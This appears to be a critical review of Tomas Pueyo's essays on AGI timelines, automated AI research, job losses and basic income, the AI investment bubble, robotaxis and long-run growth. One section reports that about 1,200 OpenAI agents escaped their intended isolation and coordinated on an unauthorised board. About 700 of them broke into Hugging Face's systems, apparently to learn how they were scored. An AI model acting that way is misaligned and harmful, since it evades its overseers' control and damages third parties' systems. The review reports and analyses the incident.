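Pueyo described AGI as AI that can be trusted with "several weeks of tough, independent work". Three working weeks come to 120 hours. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. (Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, rounds this up to about a working week, but 27 hours is nearer three and a half days.) Getting from 27 to 120 hours takes log₂(120/27), or 2.15 doublings, which is a little under eight months. Other assumptions give other dates:

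| Assumption | Months from November 2026 | 120 hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 8 | July 2027 |
| The same, but the true horizon is 2.3 times longer | 3 | March 2027 |
| The same, but the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 12 | November 2027 |
| 80% success, using Pueyo's ratio of 0.32 | 14 | January 2028 |
| 50% success, doubling every 7 months | 15 | February 2028 |
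| 80% success, using GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 | 17 | April 2028 |

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. Human times are a weak point for long tasks because, in January 2026, METR had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

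All six dates assume that the trend continues, which it may not. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once the new kind of training took up a large share of computing budgets, but doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AIs, so part of the earlier growth was easier than it looked. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so this finding casts less doubt on the extrapolation from 27 hours. The dates also assume, more doubtfully, that success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to work without them.

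### The Metaculus dates moved later

Pueyo also relayed forecasts by others. These are the main ones from the two essays:

| Forecaster | January 2025 essay | November 2025 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak AGI | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
| Metaculus, AGI | In about six years (2031) | 2033 |
| Metaculus, superintelligence | End of 2029 | Not given |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Not given | End of 2025 or early 2026 |
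| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2026 or 2027 | 2026–2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No date, but "confident we know how to build AGI" | 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | In three to five years | "Over the next 5 to 10 years" |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Not given | Shortly after 2030 |

In January, Pueyo emphasized that the forecast date for AGI had moved a year earlier in six months. By November, the date for weak AGI had moved back by a year and the date for AGI by about two, but he mentioned neither change. He instead highlighted the most likely months, September 2026 for weak AGI ("in 10 months!") and April 2029 for AGI. Forecasts like these have a long tail of late dates, so the most likely month comes well before the median date. A reader of only the November essay would have thought that forecasters were growing more confident.

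The slippage is weak evidence that AI progress had slowed. ryan_greenblatt judged in August 2025 that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before, but without the very large jumps some had thought possible. Forecast dates also depend on the details of the question. For instance, labs have little commercial reason to attempt the Turing test and the Atari game that the weak AGI question requires. Pueyo thought the date for the harder question was late because that question includes robotics, which is a plausible explanation.

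Forecasts from 2026 are even further apart. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, with a panel of experts and skilled forecasters whose median forecast is 2050. The panel's strict definition requires AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

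### Soon or much later

Pueyo borrowed another argument from Aschenbrenner to explain why AGI should come within years or take far longer. Labs are increasing their spending at an unsustainable rate and using up the easiest improvements to chips and algorithms, so progress will be faster in the next few years than in the decades after.

Suppose, for illustration, that effective computing, meaning raw computing multiplied by gains in efficiency, grows tenfold a year for four years and then 30% a year. If AGI needs 10,000 times today's level, it arrives after four years. If it needs a million times today's level, the remaining hundredfold increase takes about 18 more years.

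The argument is sound within its limits, and it fits the long tail in the Metaculus forecasts. But it doesn't establish which side of the gap we are on, because that depends on how much computing AGI requires, which nobody knows. The argument could also fail if AI takes over the search for new algorithms, since finding them might then stay easy.

### Trusting the people who build AI

In January Pueyo asked who would know best when AGI would come, and answered, "I assume it's the heads of the biggest AI labs in the world." They see unreleased models, so they know more than outsiders about the next year or so, but they also raise money and recruit staff on the promise of AGI.

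Pueyo anticipated this objection and pointed to Hassabis, a Nobel Prize winner whose lab belongs to Google, "so no need for fundraising". But Hassabis's lab still competes for researchers and needs a large share of Google's budget and chips, and Google itself answers to shareholders. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to spend their careers building it, so a survey of lab chiefs will lean toward early dates even if all of them are honest.

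A better reason to listen to Hassabis is that he also complained about hype when he gave his estimate, which was later than Amodei's. But the November essay gives an even later estimate from Hassabis, and Pueyo did not comment on the change.

Another problem with the November essay is that Pueyo set out to discover whether the big AI companies were right to expect AGI soon, but counted what they say and spend among his reasons for thinking so. Their spending is evidence that they are sincere, or afraid of being left behind, but it doesn't show that they are right. Musk's date has already passed without an AI that fits any definition in the essay, and Amodei's forecast runs to the end of 2027.

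### Automated research by late 2026

Pueyo expected AI to reach the level of AI researchers in "a matter of a few years". A year later, it has not reached that level, but it has come much closer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

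In November OpenAI reported that agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the gain may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. Results also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for running models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI's staff complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra but said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for the model's successor.

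Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Outside evaluators then found that the company's models had improved at about 1.9 times the historical rate, and they thought AI was probably the main cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the assessment themselves.

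Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress would require better algorithms to arrive two to three times as fast, because they are only one source of progress. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times, and by more as good ideas get harder to find. Her guess of about tenfold is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported informally. She works at METR but had no part in the study.

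Google's data on how its own staff use AI are much less dramatic. By Naam's calculation, the 80% horizon inside Google is about nine minutes, 1/177 of the 26.7 hours extrapolated from METR's chart. That figure measures how reliably AI handles single tasks, not how fast research is moving, so it doesn't contradict the findings at Anthropic. A company that wanted only to excite investors probably wouldn't have published such data, so the incentives of lab leaders don't always have the effect critics expect.

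Current AI falls short of Pueyo's automated researcher most clearly in judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing which question to investigate is a large part of research, and models are hard to train to do this because the results take so long to check.

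Even so, some well-known forecasters have moved towards Pueyo's dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows things down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, which is close to Pueyo's definition of AGI. Before METR's report, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

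The "straight shot" from there to superintelligence is a separate claim. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the findings at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Doubling the pace without running short of computing power rules out the strictest version of the view that chips will limit AI progress. A shortage could still slow progress later, when thousands of automated researchers are waiting to run experiments on the same machines.

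## Jobs, wealth and new warnings, November 2025 to December 2026

After arguing that AGI was near, Pueyo spent the rest of November 2025 writing about how it would affect the economy. He began with *Compute—the Oil of the 21st Century* (2025), which explains that companies were betting trillions of dollars on data centres because their plan to automate AI research required far more computing power. Pueyo later wrote in *AI in 2026* (2026) that the essay's main finding was that computing power had grown tenfold every two years and had to keep doing so. That means doubling about every seven months. Nvidia's newest chips cut the cost of training only fourfold from the previous generation, so the labs would also have to keep spending more.

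### Which jobs go first

*When AI Takes Our Jobs* (2025) opens in New York in 2035. Alice, a marketing director, has replaced her whole team with AI tools and made millions for her company. Then an android delivers her dismissal notice and a household robot she is buying in instalments. Unemployment is 20%, and her son has never found work.

Pueyo expects new graduates and low-skilled staff to lose out first, followed by middle managers. A senior executive who once needed dozens of analysts will direct a dozen AI agents instead. Auditors, lawyers, translators, loan officers and customer service staff are also among the workers he considers at risk. Within each occupation, the most productive people will do even more with AI and get large raises, while the least productive will have to compete with it. Some of those who lose their jobs will retrain as nurses or electricians, and others will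 settle for lower pay. In his account, average pay could rise while the middle class shrinks.

The argument builds on a series he wrote in March 2023. In *When Will AI Take Your Job* he used the history of textiles to show that automation can first add jobs and later destroy them. If the work needed to make a garment falls from ten days to three and its price halves, people must buy more than 3.3 times as many garments for employment to grow. At first they did, because most people owned very few clothes. Once they had enough, demand levelled off and further automation cut jobs. In *Automation* (2023) he rejected the reassurance that we have been automating work for 200 years and still have full employment.

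The textile example explains how one industry loses workers, but customers who save money on clothes spend it on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. Pueyo's argument therefore also depends on AI taking many of those new jobs. If AI can do all human work, it will take them. With weaker AI, the outcome depends on how many tasks it still can't do.

Pueyo thinks the best counterargument comes from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that once intelligence is plentiful, other things will limit growth, such as housing rules, drug approvals and environmental reviews. Pueyo says this is why economists expect AI to add only about 0.5% a year to growth, while people who work in AI expect 3–5%. He answers that regulations survive because interest groups work hard to keep them, and that AI could automate the lobbyists' work. But the interest groups could use AI too, with more money to spend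 on it than the scattered public. He also argues that very fast growth is possible because GDP per person grew by 7.2% a year from 1934 to 1944. But that decade began in the Depression and ended in a world war, so much of the growth came from putting idle people and factories back to work.

### The path to "socialism and poverty"

Pueyo worries less about the distant future, when machines make nearly everything cheap, than about the years before it. He expects people who have lost their jobs to vote for politicians like Zohran Mamdani, the socialist New Yorkers had just elected mayor. These governments would raise taxes on people who still earn a lot, but entrepreneurs and AI companies can move to Texas, Dubai or Singapore, so revenue would fall. Governments would then borrow or print money to keep paying benefits, causing inflation, defaults and business failures. More people would lose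 their jobs, and the cycle would repeat. This is the path to "socialism and poverty" in the subtitle of *AI: How Do We Avoid Societal Collapse and Build a Utopia?* (2025). He expects it to reach Europe, Canada and Australia before the United States, which has most of the AI companies to tax, or China, which already restricts the movement of people and capital.

Each step is possible, but Pueyo gives no numbers for any of them. The spiral happens only if so many high earners leave that a higher tax rate brings in less money. He writes that some people are already moving but doesn't estimate how many. His precedent, the revolutions of 1848, is also weak. He blames them on the upheaval of the Industrial Revolution, but several of the places he lists, such as Moldova and the Ottoman Empire, had hardly industrialised. Britain, which had industrialised most, had no revolution.

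People are already angry about AI, before any mass unemployment. *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026) notes that most people oppose data centres, which have little material effect on them, and expects jobs to matter much more. This supports Pueyo's view that AI will cause political conflict, but so far the conflict is over data centres, not over taxing the industry's founders.

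### A basic income and how to pay for it

Pueyo's main remedy is a universal basic income (UBI), the same monthly payment to everyone. He works backwards from a world in which machines do everything. People would still want more beach houses than the planet has room for, so society would need prices to decide what the machines should build. A UBI of $10,000 a month would give everyone an equal say in that decision.

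The harder case is the period when machines do 90% of the work. Pueyo divides the remaining workers into service workers, such as nurses and electricians, and "automators", who build the AI systems that replace everyone else. If the universal basic income is too high, nobody will train as a nurse, and if it is too low, people will starve. He suggests $1,000 a month, in an economy where lunch costs $1 and a flat in a cheap area costs $200 a month. He wants successful automators to become very rich, because their fortunes will attract competitors who drive prices down.

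Pueyo also considers who would pay for his UBI. He asked the chatbot Grok to estimate the free cash flow of seven big technology companies in 2025, and it gave $450 billion, or $110 a month for each US resident. Even if the government took all of that, it would cover only 11% of the UBI. He adds that the system would be about eight times less viable than today's, because 10% of people would support the other 90%. Here he counts workers but ignores how much they produce. If machines did 90% of the work, output per worker would be far higher, and the companies' profits probably would be too. The difficulty would be taxing that output, and this part of his argument is stronger.

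Pueyo rejects a tax on robots because nobody can say what counts as one and the tax would slow the automation he wants. He prefers to tax land, since owners can't move it to Dubai to avoid the tax. His favourite version is the Harberger tax, under which owners declare what their property is worth, pay tax on that value, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. The risk of losing the property discourages owners from declaring a low value to save tax, but it would also worry people who want to stay in their homes. Pueyo also likes the idea of a national fund that invests in AI companies and pays for the UBI from the dividends, but doubts that governments have the discipline to build one. He would cut pensions, raise the retirement age, make students pay for university, and do everything possible to make housing, healthcare and education cheaper.

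Cowen doubts that voters would accept a UBI, and thinks governments are already building a messier one out of disability payments, pensions and tax credits. Pueyo agrees that governments are already doing this. His list of likely steps includes benefits rising until everyone can live comfortably, which is hard to reconcile with a path to poverty. The next day he published *If I Were King, How Would I Prepare for AI?* (2025), a premium article on the measures he would take as monarch of a medium-sized developed country. He chose a monarch to avoid "all the politicking", but that leaves out much of the problem, because angry voters drive his spiral.

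The series is also hard to reconcile with his earlier warnings. He now wants "as much automation, as fast as possible", but in 2023 he thought waiting years or decades for a safe AGI would be justified. One reader pointed out that the case for speed stops making sense once you include the risk of extinction. Pueyo mentions that risk only as a condition, "if an AI superintelligence doesn't kill us all".

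### Cheap goods and lost incomes

Several readers doubted that abundance would reach them. One wrote that even a 90% fall in prices doesn't much help somebody who has lost all their income. The machines that made the goods cheap could also put some people out of work. This reader rejected the reply that owners can't get rich if nobody can afford their products, arguing that people who own enough robots don't need customers, because the robots can make whatever their owners want. Another reader doubted that robot-made goods would be cheap, since robots need power, maintenance and raw materials.

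The first reader also thought that people without robots could not build their own economy, because anyone with a little money would spend it on robot goods. This argument is less convincing, because once their money ran out, they could no longer buy from the robots' owners and would have a reason to trade with each other again. But they would be in serious trouble if the owners had also bought up the land and energy.

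The UBI is in effect Pueyo's reply, since it gives people an income that doesn't depend on a job. The reader had reached the same conclusion, but expected AI owners to use their political influence to block the taxes, while Pueyo expects them to leave the country. Either would make the money hard to collect, but a land tax deals better with owners leaving than with owners blocking taxes.

### The bubble and the job market in 2026

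In January 2026 Pueyo warned that much of the demand for AI was subsidised. A task might cost an AI company a few dollars and the user nothing, which works only if demand keeps growing and costs keep falling. OpenAI was projecting $100 billion in revenue and would have to raise tens of billions of dollars a year until 2030. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI companies will need $2 trillion in combined annual revenue by 2030 to pay for their computing, and will fall $800 billion short.

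Anthropic's accounts provide a partial test. Demand grew as Pueyo had said it must, with revenue reaching $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in November 2026. The operating loss was $567 million, so the company spent about $1.03 for every dollar it earned. Any remaining subsidy was small for the company as a whole, although some users may cost far more than they pay. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

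The company's costs are less encouraging. Anthropic blamed its loss, which followed a quarter of operating profit, mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Quarterly growth also slowed, from about 144% to 47%. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can afford this only if it keeps growing fast for years. The bubble had not burst by December 2026, but much more money now depended on continued growth.

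Pueyo also doubted that Nvidia could keep its near-monopoly in AI chips, because Google had spent a decade developing its own, but he gave no date. Nvidia had record quarterly revenue of more than $96 billion in August 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), and Amazon ordered two million more of its chips. These figures don't show whether he was right, because a company's sales can rise while its market share falls.

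The evidence on jobs fits the order of events Pueyo described better than it fits the scale. In *When AI Takes Our Jobs* he had suggested that AI might be why new graduates were struggling to find work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

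Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weak economy. A general slump alone would not explain the American gap, because the Stanford researchers compared exposed young workers with their peers. But the two studies cover different countries and measure different things, so both may be right.

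There is less sign of the second wave. Meta considered cutting some teams by 60% and replacing people with AI agents, but dropped the plan after the agents took "large-scale, disruptive actions", according to a report that AI Forecast Ledger summarises. This is only one company, and the agents are improving quickly.

### Robotaxis

Pueyo made his most concrete forecast about automation in March 2025, when he wrote in *Robotaxis Are Here* that self-driving taxis would upend daily transport within one to five years, or between March 2026 and March 2030. He also relayed analysts' more aggressive forecast that robotaxis would replace cabs between 2025 and 2027 and car ownership after 2028.

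An Uber ride costs about $2 a mile, of which the driver gets $1.15, Uber takes $0.60 and running the car costs $0.25. Pueyo estimated that a self-driving ride would cost $1.10 a mile. He removed the driver's pay, doubled the running cost to cover the self-driving equipment and kept Uber's $0.60. A ride with a human driver would still cost $1.40 a mile if Uber gave up its whole margin. Pueyo expected self-driving prices to fall further until commuters sold their cars.

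Three days later the transport newsletter Changing Lanes published a rebuttal. *Contra Pueyo on Robotaxis* (2025) welcomed robotaxis but called Pueyo's dates "ludicrously soon". It argued that companies had been promising them within two or three years for a decade, and had missed those dates because the last rare situations are much harder to handle than the first 99%. It also argued that regulators would approve the cars one city at a time, that snow and heavy rain would interfere with their sensors, and that large fleets would need chargers, depots and kerb space. One of Pueyo's readers added that crowded cities don't have enough road space for everybody who now takes the train.

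Waymo, Google's sister company, had told the public to expect it in ten cities in 2025. In December, *How Robotaxis Are Transforming Cities* (Krohn, 2025) listed five cities with a driverless service and put robotaxis at about 10% of shared rides in some US cities, up from nothing two years earlier. Waymo has since opened to the public in 14 cities and driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. One of the new cities is Denver, which has snowy winters, though Changing Lanes had expected any fast growth to be limited to the sunbelt.

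Pueyo's bet on Tesla has gone worse. He thought Tesla had every advantage over Waymo except working driverless cars. To allow for Elon Musk's optimism, he moved his estimate for the start of its expansion to mid-2026. In *The Race between Waymo, Cybercab, and Uber* he wrote that Tesla's supervised system was about seven times safer than human drivers. But a person was watching the road and could take over, so the figure is weak evidence of how safely the car would drive alone. Tesla missed its 2025 deadline for removing safety staff from its cars in Austin, according to Autonomy Markets' *Waymo's PR Problem and Tesla's Missed Deadlines* (2026).

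In January 2026 Pueyo told readers that new data had changed his conclusions about robotaxis, and explained how in a premium article. His five-year window has not ended, but a tenth of rides in the best cities is far from upending transport, and the analysts' date for replacing cabs now looks unachievable. Uber's chief executive, who has an interest in a slow transition, expects robotaxis to displace drivers in 10 to 15 years (Slashdot, *Uber CEO Says Robotaxis Could Displace Drivers in 10 To 15 Years*).

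### "The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All"

Pueyo returned to the subject of human extinction on 30 July 2026 with *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, subtitled "AGI Dispatch Summer 2026". The title and date suggest that it refers to the break-in that month by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although neither the title nor the subtitle mentions the incident.

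METR published its investigation a month later. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated were communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) traces the behaviour to training that rewarded persistence, combined with tasks that were sometimes impossible without internet access. He also notes that METR and its partner, Redwood Research, did not cover a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which he finds even more worrying.

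If "dress rehearsal" refers to this incident, the phrase is fair in one respect. The agents were not trying to hurt anyone, but an ordinary goal led them to escape, cooperate and break into another company's computers. That is close to instrumental convergence, the argument Pueyo borrowed from Bostrom in 2023, and it is much better evidence for that argument than the chatbot errors he cited then.

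"Killing us all" goes well beyond METR's findings. Agents that pursue a better score are a long way from agents able to wipe out humanity, and people discovered what had happened. Researchers can also learn from a rehearsal, which slightly weakens Pueyo's 2023 claim that they must get alignment right on the first attempt.

### Robin Hanson's growth modes

In *The Dawn of Magic*, on 4 December 2026, Pueyo placed AI at the end of a four-billion-year acceleration. He draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who divides history into periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. Pueyo describes the series as growth in information and gives each period's doubling time and approximate length. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

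| What doubled | Doubling time in years | Speed-up over the previous step | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of DNA | 400 million | – | 10 |
| Brain size | 35 million | 11 times | 14 |
| Number of hominids | 250,000 | 140 times | 8 |
| Number of farmers | 1,000 | 250 times | 10 |
| Economic output | 20 | 50 times | 10 |
| Transistors | 2 | 10 times | 40 |

Each step is 10 to 250 times faster than the one before. Dividing the two-year doubling time of transistors by those factors gives a next doubling time of 3 to 73 days. The timing of the next step is just as hard to predict from the series. The first five periods each lasted 8 to 14 doublings, and a transistor period of that length would have ended in the 1970s.

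A bigger problem is that Pueyo changes what he measures. Bacteria in a warm dish can double in 20 minutes, and could do so long before brains existed, so anyone who can choose a new quantity at each step can find an acceleration. The three middle rows of the table, below brain size, are the most comparable, because people lived close to subsistence for most of history and output grew roughly in line with population.

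Transistors did not start a new period of economic growth. If they had, output would now double every two years, or grow by 41% a year. Through seventy years of ever cheaper chips, it has grown at roughly the industrial rate, which Pueyo puts at about 3.5% a year. He calls the doubling of transistors a "doubling of intelligence", but by the scaling law he relied on in November 2025, doubling the computing power cuts a language model's prediction error by only about 3%.

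If we leave out the transistors, two large accelerations remain, one with the shift to farming and one with the shift to industry. Another of similar size would make output double every one to five months. Pueyo is right that somebody in 1700 would have laughed at the growth rates that followed, so sounding strange is a poor reason to rule this figure out. But he also writes that history "could not be any other way", and we can't conclude from two accelerations, thousands of years apart, that a third has to happen or that AI will cause it.
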